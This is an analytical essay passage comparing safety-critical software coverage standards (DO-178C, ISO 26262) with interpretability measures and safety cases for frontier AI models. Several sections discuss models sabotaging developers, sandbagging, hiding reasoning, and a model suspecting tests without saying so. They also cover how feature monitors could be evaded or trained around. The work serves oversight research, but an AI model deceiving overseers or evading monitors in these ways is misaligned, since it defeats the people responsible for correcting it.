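It is also unclear how many features a complete list would contain. When researchers train a larger dictionary, a broad feature often breaks up into several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. In a related problem called feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a broad one. The broad feature can then end up covering, for example, American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

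Splitting could mean that no single feature stands for deception. Someone searching for it might instead find hundreds of narrow features, each of which looks like an ordinary matter of tone or tact. Researchers deal with splitting by grouping related features by hand, but Ameisen and colleagues say this is laborious and probably loses information.

Features can also be too narrow because they describe single tokens and miss properties of the whole reply. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the average of a model's activations over a whole reply, instead of on each token. One reply in their data wrongly states that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The features for individual tokens picked up digits and numerical reasoning. An overseer would want to know that the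 answer was wrong, and only the averaged features included one for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle.

The averaged autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 9.7% on averages, while the ordinary autoencoder had an error of 16.2% on individual tokens. But on individual tokens, the averaged autoencoder had an error of 180%, which is worse than guessing zero every time. The 9.7% and 16.2% are therefore percentages of different totals, and a developer could raise a score by choosing to explain a coarser description of the model.

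### Dividing the weights instead

Some researchers have tried to divide a network's weights into parts that each carry out one function, because the weights, unlike the activations, are the same for every input.

Apollo Research published attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. Bushnaq and Heimersheim both worked on it. The method trains a set of parts whose weights must add up to those of the original network. For each input, it estimates how much each part contributes to the output, keeps the few that contribute most, and checks that the network still produces the same output with only those. Training also favours simple parts.

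Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced later that year, breaks each layer's weights into pieces that each respond to one direction in the layer's input and write to one direction in its output. For each input, a small helper network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalizes any resulting change in the network's output. Removing a piece with an importance of 0, fully or partly, must therefore leave the output unchanged. In both papers, the researchers tested their methods on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they largely knew in advance.

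Requiring the parts to add up to the model's original weights gives a sounder total for a completeness score than a dictionary of features does. Any remainder is also a set of weights, so researchers can list it as another part. An unusual prompt cannot create a new residual, because the weights do not change.

But a fixed total does not make the parts meaningful. Suppose a layer takes two inputs, x and y, and has two outputs, 3x + y and x + 3y. One can divide it in several ways, including these:

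| Division | Part 1 | Part 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By shared function | 2x + 2y and 2x + 2y | x − y and y − x |
| By output | 3x + y and 0 | 0 and x + 3y |

Both divisions add up exactly, so choosing between them requires another standard, such as how few parts each input needs. Researchers can check that standard only on the inputs they try.

A percentage of the weights explained would also have the weakness of an average loss. Under the first division, part 1 accounts for 80% of the sum of the squared weights (16 of 20), so someone who understood only part 1 could report that the layer was 80% explained. But when x is 1 and y is −1, part 1 contributes nothing, and the whole output comes from part 2. Because the parts add up to the layer's weights, the dangerous part must be somewhere on the list, which a dictionary can't guarantee, but the percentage explained doesn't show whether anyone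 has found it.

Parameter decomposition may be most useful for attention, where attribution graphs are weakest. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts that no single tool will dominate and suggests using parameter decomposition for attention. He considers the neuron layers fairly tractable already.

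### The case for counting neurons

A network's neurons are also a fixed set, and the model comes with a complete list of them. Researchers mostly stopped using neurons as units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) studied a small model and concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

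Evidence for reconsidering neurons accumulated during 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

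Cammarata warns against relying on the precise figure, which depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another began by detecting the letters "iy" in training, grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains those letters. Whether that is one function or two is a matter of judgement. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models explain some of the increase, but the two projects also used different standards.

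The total is at least well defined. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, which gives about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. If the audited sample is representative, nobody understands 2% to 4% of them, or roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. A reader could look up each one, which is impossible with an error node.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examined what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap tested their findings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure counts occasions, while Cammarata's counts neurons, so a neuron that contributes one concept in recipes and an unrelated one in legal documents could pass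 Shone and Dunlap's test every time.

Their approach also shows that a label can omit a neuron's effect on the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the model names John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it names the fourth Gospel's author. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

### What the neuron figures leave open

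*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's more technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, known as experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss was 2.00, for example, it would rise to about 2.06. On the illustrative compute curve from the discussion of loss recovered, this is equivalent to losing about two thirds of the training compute.

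Tigges and colleagues also tested their labels by prediction, which is a better check than whether they sound plausible. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test concerns strong activations, where descriptions work best, and would be harder to pass if thousands of neurons were simulated at once.

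*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times higher because the largest model has so many more neurons. The percentage therefore makes larger models look easier to explain, even though a person would have more to read. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply, notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods work on those companies' unpublished designs, though it considers some transfer likely.

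Neuron counts also omit attention. They solve the problem of the incomplete list, but all the difficulty is then in labeling the neurons and explaining how they interact.

### Why Nanda gave up on complete reverse engineering

In 2023, Nanda had doubted that interpretability needed to recover 99% of performance. In 2025, he went further and moved the DeepMind team away from trying to fully reverse engineer models. That December, he and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress towards complete explanations had been disappointing, and that researchers had no dependable way to tell whether a more elaborate decomposition brought them closer. They proposed to start from concrete safety problems, measure success on tasks with a checkable result, and use the simplest method that works.

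One of the team's own experiments had contributed to the change. In March 2025, they reported that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at recognizing harmful requests unlike those in the training data. If the features were the model's true units, one would expect them to help.

Nanda gave a more general reason in the May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Every method leaves some error, and models seem to contain a long tail of minor mechanisms, so researchers cannot be confident that they have found everything. Nanda still valued interpretability as one of several safeguards, a role for which partial understanding can be enough.

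The neuron findings came after these essays and may weaken the claim that progress has stalled. By Nanda's preferred practical standard, the results so far are respectable but not decisive. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered, and show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. None of these uses required explaining a set share of the network.

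## Interpretability conditions in safety cases for frontier models

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If developers had to explain a minimum share of a model before releasing it, they would show in the safety case that they had done so. No leading AI developer appears to have published a safety case with such a minimum. The most detailed proposal for using interpretability in a safety case instead requires that the model be unable to do serious harm without activating features that researchers already monitor.

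### Grosse's condition

The proposal is one of three in Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), written for Anthropic's alignment blog. ASL-4 was a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models more dangerous than any the company had at the time. The sketches are hypothetical examples, not company policy, and deal with sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines its developer's work or oversight.

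In the interpretability sketch, developers use sparse autoencoders or a similar method to find features that would accompany sabotage, and monitor those features while the model is in use. A feature of high concern might represent the intent to carry out a harmful plan. If such features activate more than a handful of times, inside or outside the company, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. Features of medium concern, such as deception, are a problem only in some contexts, since a model may lie harmlessly while playing a character.

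The central claim is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering this monitoring and a detailed analysis of the session. This condition requires complete coverage of the routes to sabotage, not of the whole model. Suppose a model has 30 million features, and developers monitor 40 of them. The condition holds if every route to sabotage passes through at least one of the 40, even if nobody understands the rest. If a single route avoids them all, the condition fails, even if researchers have explained 99.9% of the model's features. Neither loss recovered nor a completeness score could establish that the condition holds.

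The argument also depends on the assumption that a model cannot manipulate its own activations to evade the monitor. Grosse finds it implausible that a model could work out how to do this on its first attempt, but admits that a real safety case would have to justify the assumption and that it is unclear how. One reader suggested testing this by asking models to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping their Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, and checking whether larger models do better.

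Developers must also avoid training the model against the features they rely on, because the model could then learn to behave badly without activating them. Similarly, under DO-178C, tests written only to achieve coverage do not count.

### Features that should almost never activate

The features that this monitoring needs are hard to find. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that a high-concern feature must almost never activate in ordinary use, or the developer would have to withdraw the model. But a sparse autoencoder learns only features that are active on some of its training data.

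Developers could look for the features in an earlier version of the model, before safety training, or record activations while the model reads transcripts of harmful behaviour. They could also prompt or alter the model to behave badly. In each case, they would have to assume that the same features activate when the finished model misbehaves on its own. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could show this is likely but would struggle to be highly confident.

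A reply on behalf of the sketch agreed that this was an open problem and suggested that a combination of features might work better than a single one. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm if the feature for a harmful plan is active and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not.

False alarms are a further difficulty. Even at one false alarm per billion tokens, a remarkably low rate, the monitor would raise 1,000 false alarms over a trillion tokens. The rule about a handful of activations would then force the developer to withdraw a harmless model.

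### Three misaligned models as a test

Grosse proposes to validate the method with a game in which a red team trains a model to misbehave in a particular context while avoiding detection, and a blue team tries to catch it with the interpretability tools. Researchers call such deliberately misaligned models "model organisms". If switching off a feature stops the bad behaviour, the feature was necessary for it, at least in that model.

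A reader of the sketch objected that this does not show the feature is necessary for sabotage in general. Another model might use an unknown combination of features, or a mechanism that features describe badly, and more intelligent models would probably have more ways to cause harm. A more optimistic commenter considered a feature that proved necessary in every case across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and that researchers had found without much tuning on those cases. The commenter would be more than 80% confident that such a feature would catch a given attempt at sabotage, but doubted that anyone would find one. Catching four attempts in five would reduce the number that succeed by a factor of five.

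The number of model organisms matters too. The sketch relies on three, and one critic guessed that the monitor could succeed on all of them and still have about a one-in-three chance of failing completely in real use. A standard calculation is similarly discouraging. It assumes that the monitor has the same chance of missing each misaligned model and has caught every one so far. The table shows the highest miss rate that such a record cannot rule out with 95% confidence.

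| Misaligned models tested, all caught | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even these figures depend on the assumption that a model misaligned by accident would resemble the ones researchers built. Grosse wrote that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

### The case for Claude Opus 4

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Interpretability contributed almost nothing to this conclusion. Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that its audit of the model's goals did not use tools for examining the model's internals "in any significant way".

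The argument relied largely on the model's weaknesses. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it was bad at hiding what it was doing even when prompted to. The audit used well over a dozen behavioural tests and other techniques, along with hundreds of hours of human interaction. Anthropic also monitored most internal use of its coding tool, and was somewhat reassured that earlier models had behaved much the same after release as in testing.

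In assessing whether Opus 4 might be pretending to be less capable than it was, Anthropic would have hoped to rely somewhat more on the model's internals if it had not already deployed similar models. Anthropic also expects interpretability to offer firmer assurance against models that deliberately undermine their evaluations, a risk that becomes harder to rule out as models improve. The need for interpretability therefore grows with a model's novelty and its ability to deceive, but the report does not quantify either.

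*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had no target for risk, so an amount would have been hard to derive. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a predetermined level. They also could not agree on a precise probability. The evaluation organisation METR and an internal review team endorsed the overall assessment, with doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

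A forum post, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, suggests that a company might have to show that its chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime was below 0.25%. This target resembles the failure rates that regulators set for aircraft systems and has the same drawback for software, because nobody knows how to convert it into the share of a model that must be explained.

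### Signs of suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview

Interpretability had a larger role in 2026. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has a subsection called "Exploratory interpretability investigations" in its discussion of sabotage. In April, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools indicated that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not say so in its written reasoning.

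This finding bears on Anthropic's argument in the Opus 4 report that the model could hardly have faked good behaviour across so many tests without revealing in writing that it was reasoning about them. Opus 4 gave clear written signs of suspicion in about 5% of its conversations with an automated auditor. The two percentages come from different models and tests, so they do not show a trend. But someone who read only the transcripts would have missed the suspicion in Mythos Preview, so the absence of written signs is weaker evidence for later models.

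The suspicion is the kind of warning sign Habryka suggested in 2023, and researchers could detect it without explaining most of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise describes using interpretability in a safety case only to detect misalignment, with red-team results or other evidence supporting the detector's accuracy. For this use, the relevant measure is how often the detector is right.

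### How developers grade danger

The original version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic warned that the higher levels might require research breakthroughs to give affirmative evidence that a model was safe. For ASL-4, it mentioned possibly using interpretability to demonstrate mechanistically that a model was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours. This is probably the closest that a major developer's framework has come to requiring interpretability at a particular safety level, but the policy did not specify how much of the model the demonstration had to cover.

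The idea did not become an interpretability threshold. By 2025, Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" once a model passed a certain capability threshold. The case would present evidence on capabilities, alignment and safeguards "as relevant", so developers could decide how much of it should come from interpretability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is organised around risk reports, external review and a safety roadmap, and covers the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in an appendix.

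Other developers also grade models by capability. In the 2025 versions of their frameworks, OpenAI distinguished "High" from "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" for different kinds of danger. Neither company tied its grades to the share of a model that researchers can explain.

Aviation's software levels depend on how an aircraft uses the software, so the same code could be Level A in one system and Level D in another. A capability grade depends on what the model could do, for an attacker or on its own, so a model has the same grade whether a customer uses it to draft emails or to control machinery. That makes sense for dangers such as help with weapons, which do not depend on the intended use, but a customer cannot use the grade to decide how well they should understand the model before relying on it for a particular job.

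Anthropic's risk reports also rate the danger that remains after safeguards. The August 2026 report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Such a rating could not set evidence requirements the way a software level does. Engineers assign a software level before they know the test results, and more testing doesn't change it. A rating of remaining risk already takes the evidence into account. If it also determined how much evidence to require, reassuring evidence would lower both the rating and the requirement that had led the developer to gather it.

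Researchers at SaferAI (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Some safety-assurance researchers doubt that AI developers are making safety cases in the established sense. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that the AI literature has borrowed the term, the basic idea and the rationale but departs from the methods. AI researchers often justify safety cases by their long use in other industries, but that record is relevant only if AI developers adopt those industries' techniques.

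Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they start developing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly argue, once a model is finished, that tests have found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with bird-strike tests as only one step. For AI, such decisions might include changing the training data to limit knowledge of weapons, or considering the risks of a model with unreadable reasoning before building it. A developer who followed this advice would consider interpretability when choosing a design, as Salay and Czarnecki proposed for cars, instead of measuring it at the end.

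They also criticise a published example that cites test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why those results are enough. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to aviation, since Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C usually lacks the same kind of explanation.

The critics' larger fear is "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision already made. They do not accuse AI researchers of intending this, and they consider the evaluation methods rigorous.

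In partial defence, AISI says it is unsure how much formal structure suits AI safety cases, and expects the most important details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the structure. It also says that the 2024 sketches were meant to map uncertainties and open problems, so nobody should expect high confidence from them. These points answer the complaint about missing steps better than the one about timing.

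Anthropic finished the report on its pilot months after releasing Opus 4, but the work did affect how the company trains models. METR's questions revealed internal miscommunication about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. It had, and this probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. Anthropic moved away from the practice in newer models and says that working with METR accelerated some of the changes.

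Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, suggest turning safety arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case should fit its particular system and change with it, which a fixed rule prevents. A requirement to explain a minimum share of a model would be such a rule. But aviation regulators rely on fixed objectives for software, and researchers had to reconstruct the safety argument behind them afterwards. The objection is therefore stronger against treating a threshold as a safety case than against having a threshold at all.

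## Where the comparison holds and where it fails for learned weights

Software standards, coverage measures for neural networks and scores for explanations all produce percentages, but they differ in what they count and in what developers have to do when the percentage is too low.

| Case | What it counts | Out of what total | What a gap means | What developers must do | Link to danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
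| Aircraft code (DO-178C) | Statements, decisions or conditions that requirements-based tests exercise | All of them in the program | A missing test, a missing requirement, or code nobody asked for | Close or explain every gap | The software level sets the criterion |
| Car code (ISO 26262) | Statements, branches or conditions that tests exercise | All of them in the unit | Much the same | Add tests or give a rationale | The ASIL sets the recommendation |
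| Neuron coverage | Neurons that some test activates | All neurons | Unclear | Nothing | None |
| Loss recovered | Performance that survives under the explanation | Performance lost when the part is removed | A wrong, incomplete or clumsy explanation | Nothing | None |
| Completeness score | Influence that does not come from error nodes | All influence in one graph | Steps that the features do not describe | Nothing | None |
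| Grosse's condition on monitored features | Routes to sabotage that trigger an alarm | All routes, which nobody can list | Sabotage could go unnoticed | Find another argument or withhold the model | Applies to one tier of dangerous models |

Only the two software standards combine a countable total, a duty to deal with gaps and a scale of danger. The three scores for networks have a countable total but neither the duty nor the scale. Grosse's condition has a clear link to danger, but nobody can count its total.

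### The search for a derived threshold

Nobody appears to have published an interpretability threshold derived from the software standards. The closest attempt is the 2017 proposal by Cheng and colleagues to link neurons to features and replace the MC/DC coverage criterion with proof. They started from what certification is meant to establish, namely that the specification is right, that people can understand the implementation, and that the implementation is correct. But they did not say what share of the neurons developers must link to features.

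A later paper from the same group, *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018), gives interpretability a score based on whether an image classifier relies on the right part of a picture. The method is to cover one small patch at a time and note each position where this pushes the probability of the correct answer below a chosen value. The score is the share of those positions that lie on the object. In the paper's example, five of the nine positions are on the pedestrian, for a score of 56%. The other four are background, so the network may be recognising pedestrians partly by their surroundings. The paper gives no pass mark and does not connect the score to an ASIL.

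Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, ask whether engineers could develop neural networks with the discipline used for civil aircraft software. Their toolbox makes measurements of a network part of a structured safety argument, and a version of it helped improve a motorway-driving component that Audi developed. They explicitly use aviation as a precedent for engineering discipline, but they do not derive a threshold from it.

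*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Salay and Czarnecki with the idea of applying different network coverage criteria at different ASILs, as car makers do with statement coverage and MC/DC. Their idea applies to testing rather than to explanations. EASA also grades the machine-learning objectives in its concept paper by assurance level. Depending on the level, developers must satisfy an objective with an independent check, must satisfy it without one, or may decide for themselves whether to satisfy it. But *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes EASA's explainability requirements as requiring that people be able to understand a system's outputs "to an appropriate extent", which is not a numerical threshold.

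Greenblatt's figure of 99% came from comparing language models with each other. Researchers have linked tests to danger and scored explanations numerically, but they have not linked those scores to danger.

### What carries over

The most useful idea to borrow is using coverage to check other evidence, such as test results. Frontier developers rely mainly on behavioural tests, and they could record which features or neurons those tests never activated. If no test activated a feature that responds to instructions for switching off a log, that would suggest a missing test, much as an unexecuted branch does. Developers could do this without a complete explanation of the model, but they would need reliable labels for the features they examine.

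The duty to account for every gap also carries over to learned weights. Suppose explanations of two models each leave 10% of the computation unexplained. One model's gaps are spread thinly over ordinary text, while the other's are concentrated on scrambled requests for malware, where Anthropic's researchers found almost nothing but error nodes. Both explanations would get the same score, but a reviewer who saw a list of the gaps would treat the two models very differently.

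Measuring tools need validation in both fields. The FAA's researchers ran coverage tools on code for which they mostly knew the right answer. Interpretability researchers can similarly test their tools on networks in which they have planted a mechanism, or on networks with random weights, where a tool should find no meaningful mechanism. But an interpretability tool has more to get right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Programmers do the first two jobs when they write a program, so a coverage tool only has to record what ran.

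Ordered criteria are possible too. A criterion for explanations can include a weaker one and add to it, as MC/DC does with decision coverage.

### An illustrative ladder

Suppose a small network controls a pain-relief pump. Its inputs are the patient's pain score, from 0 to 10, and the units of drug given in the past hour. The pump should run when pain is above 2, unless the patient has already had more than 5 units. The network has three units:

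- demand = ReLU(pain − 2)
- limit = ReLU(drug − 5)
- output = demand − 3 × limit, and the pump runs if this is positive

The levels below are an illustration, not a proposed standard. They are modeled on statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. Each test lists the pain score followed by the amount of drug.

| What the explanation must show | Tests | A harmful output unit that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
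| Every unit turns on in a case that fits its description | (4, 0), (0, 6) | demand + 1: the pump never stops |
| Every unit turns both on and off as described | (4, 0), (0, 6) | demand: the pump ignores the limit |
| Every input to a unit can change its result independently | (4, 0), (4, 6), (0, 0) | demand − 3 × limit: severe pain overrides the limit |

The lowest level checks each unit only when it should be on. The test (0, 6) is meant to turn on the limit unit, so this level doesn't require anyone to notice that the pump is also running.

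The middle level uses the same two tests but also requires the output to be off in the second. This exposes the pump that never stops but not one that ignores the limit, because the patient in the second test has no pain and the pump would be off anyway.

The strictest coverage level changes one input at a time. Between (4, 0) and (4, 6), only the amount of drug changes, and the pump must stop at (4, 6). Between (4, 0) and (0, 0), only the pain score changes. The original network passes all three tests but is still dangerous. At a pain score of 10 with 6 units given, demand is 8 and limit is 1, so the output is 8 − 3 = 5 and the pump keeps running. At that pain score, it stops only when the drug reaches about 7.7 units.

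MC/DC would give better protection in ordinary code. If a programmer writes "in pain and not over the limit", no amount of pain can make the second condition true. In the network, both units output numbers, and a large output from one can outweigh a small output from the other. Raising the weight from 3 to 80 would reduce the largest overrun to 0.1 units, but no finite weight would remove it.

An engineer working from the requirement would probably find the fault by testing severe pain just above the limit. Anyone who read the three formulas could find it too. Neither method is easy to apply to a general language model, which has millions of units and few requirements precise enough to define a boundary to test.

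### No agreed list of parts

Anyone can count a program's statements and conditions, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers. Neurons and attention heads can respond to unrelated things, and some representations seem to extend across several layers. The features that dictionary learning finds depend on the method and the dictionary's size, so a percentage of features explained has no fixed total.

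Regulators could choose by convention which units to count, since a model's neurons and weights are fixed lists. Evidence from 2026 that most neurons have one main function makes neurons a more reasonable choice than they seemed when Sharkey and colleagues wrote. Software coverage also depends on conventions. Splitting a line of code in two can change its MC/DC score, and tools differ in what they count as a statement. Choosing units by convention mostly answers the objection about counting, but it does not make those units meaningful.

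Another option is to count situations instead of parts of the network. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) argues that the conditions programmers write are worth covering because they divide the inputs into meaningful cases, whereas people can't enforce a neuron's meaning and can only investigate it after training. The paper proposes having experts list driving conditions, such as weather and landscape, and requiring data for every pair of values from different conditions. Twenty conditions with three values each have about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. This gives developers an agreed total, but it measures how varied the data are, not how well anyone understands the network.

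### Weights without requirements

Aircraft developers record which low-level requirement each piece of code implements, often in a comment. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this cannot work for a neural network, both because its weights are hard to read and because nobody has managed to break a task such as "recognise obstacles in a city" into low-level requirements. If engineers could do that, they could write the program themselves instead of using a network. SAE International and EUROCAE likewise acknowledge that the detailed design a machine develops is not directly traceable to functional needs.

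Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings, which engineers do choose. Together these determine the weights, so they can take the place of detailed requirements. Each training image would trace to a specific situation, such as a roundabout or a one-way street. Each new version of the network would trace to the previous one, with a measurement showing that it is better. They admit that a developer could cheat by presenting the final version as a lucky first attempt.

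A conference rejected the paper, and one reviewer objected that tracing images to requirements gives no confidence that the trained network will meet those requirements. The proposal also loses one of the main benefits of tracing in ordinary software, which is that it reveals code that implements no requirement, because that code has no trace. Every weight traces to the training data, whatever function it ended up serving, so tracing would not reveal an unintended function.

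Such records are still worth keeping because they help engineers find the cause of a failure, but they cannot serve the purpose that structural coverage serves for code.

### Remainders and partial explanations

Engineers can delete dead code because it never does anything. The part of a model that an explanation leaves out usually does something, since the model performs worse without it. That part might consist of thousands of trivial behaviors, or it might include a backdoor.

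Developers could try running only the part of the model they have explained, accepting worse performance in exchange for knowing what the model does. That might be reasonable for high-risk uses. But Goodfire's experiment on a Qwen model suggests that the sacrifice would be large, because even a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training compute. The weak activations removed in that experiment also probably differ from token to token. If they do, developers could not permanently delete any neuron.

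If the unexplained part of a network has to stay, aviation's rules for deactivated code are a better model than its rules for dead code. Developers could likewise declare the unexplained part, monitor how much it contributes to each answer, and refuse to act on answers that depend heavily on it.

Coverage is also harder to measure in a model because a description of a neuron can be roughly right, whereas a program statement has either run or not. A standard could set a pass-or-fail test for each part of the model. For example, a description might pass if it predicts with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will be active on new text. Developers would then have to explain every part that failed.

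This moves the judgement into the choice of pass mark, which has to rise with the size of the mechanism. If an answer depends on 20 neurons and each description has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%, assuming the errors are independent.

### Two units that do the same job

Changing one input at a time, as the highest coverage level requires, may show no effect in a network with redundant units. Suppose training had given the pump two identical limit units, each with a weight of −3. At a pain score of 4 with 6 units of drug given, the output is 2 − 3 − 3 = −4, so the pump is off. If researchers switch off just one limit unit, the output is −1 and the pump stays off. Testing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters, but switching off both starts the pump.

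Researchers can avoid this problem by switching off related units together, an approach loosely similar to masking MC/DC. But the related units are hard to find. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which makes 1.3 trillion pairs, and some functions may have more than two copies.

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* includes a measure for judging test data that could also narrow the search for duplicate neurons. It records which on-off combinations each pair of neurons in a layer has shown. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns but only 130,560 such combinations. If two neurons are identical, one is never on while the other is off, so a missing combination could point to a duplicate. Researchers would still need to test the pairs this finds, because many unrelated pairs would also have missing combinations.

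Backups are harder to find than copies because a unit that becomes active only when another one fails will never show up on ordinary inputs. Researchers who know about the backup can hold it at its normal value while they switch off the main unit. An independent-effect criterion for networks therefore works only where researchers have already mapped a mechanism's redundancy.

### Walls inside and outside the model

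Aircraft engineers can run software of different levels on one computer if they partition it, so that a fault in one component cannot corrupt another's memory or use up its processing time. Without partitions, all the software must meet the level set by the worst failure any of it could cause. Partitioning therefore limits how much code needs MC/DC.

A general model mostly lacks partitions between its functions. It uses largely the same weights to write a poem and to issue a command to a machine, so nobody can assign the poetry function a less strict level, such as Level D. A threshold for one dangerous use would apply to more or less the whole model.

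Engineers can instead put safeguards around the model. In the pump example, a conventional program that cut the power at 5 units would make the network's fault harmless, and engineers could test that program with MC/DC. ECSS (2024), the European body for space standards, describes using machine learning inside such a "safety cage". A US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assesses a similar approach called run-time assurance, along with plans for handling failures.

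A partition used to justify a lower assurance level has to be outside the machine-learning component. EASA says developers should not lower the level of items within that component, even if they divide it up.

Using a simple program to block a model's dangerous outputs works well when the program can recognise them. It can easily check a dose against a limit, but it can't reliably recognise bad medical advice or a hidden flaw in code. Developers can still restrict what a general model can do, for example by letting it draft emails but requiring a person to send them. The required evidence could then depend on how the model is used, as it does for aviation software, and not only on its capabilities.

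### Training around the measure

Programmers can write code to suit a coverage tool, but they generally know they are doing it. Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it, because it changes the weights in whatever direction improves the score.

Suppose one training run in ten produces a harmful mechanism, and a measure detects nine in ten of these with no false alarms. If developers discard every model that fails and start from scratch, about 1.1% of passing models are harmful (0.01 out of 0.91). If they keep training each failed model until it passes, the mechanism might survive in a form that the measure misses. In the worst case, 10% of passing models are harmful, the same as with no measure.

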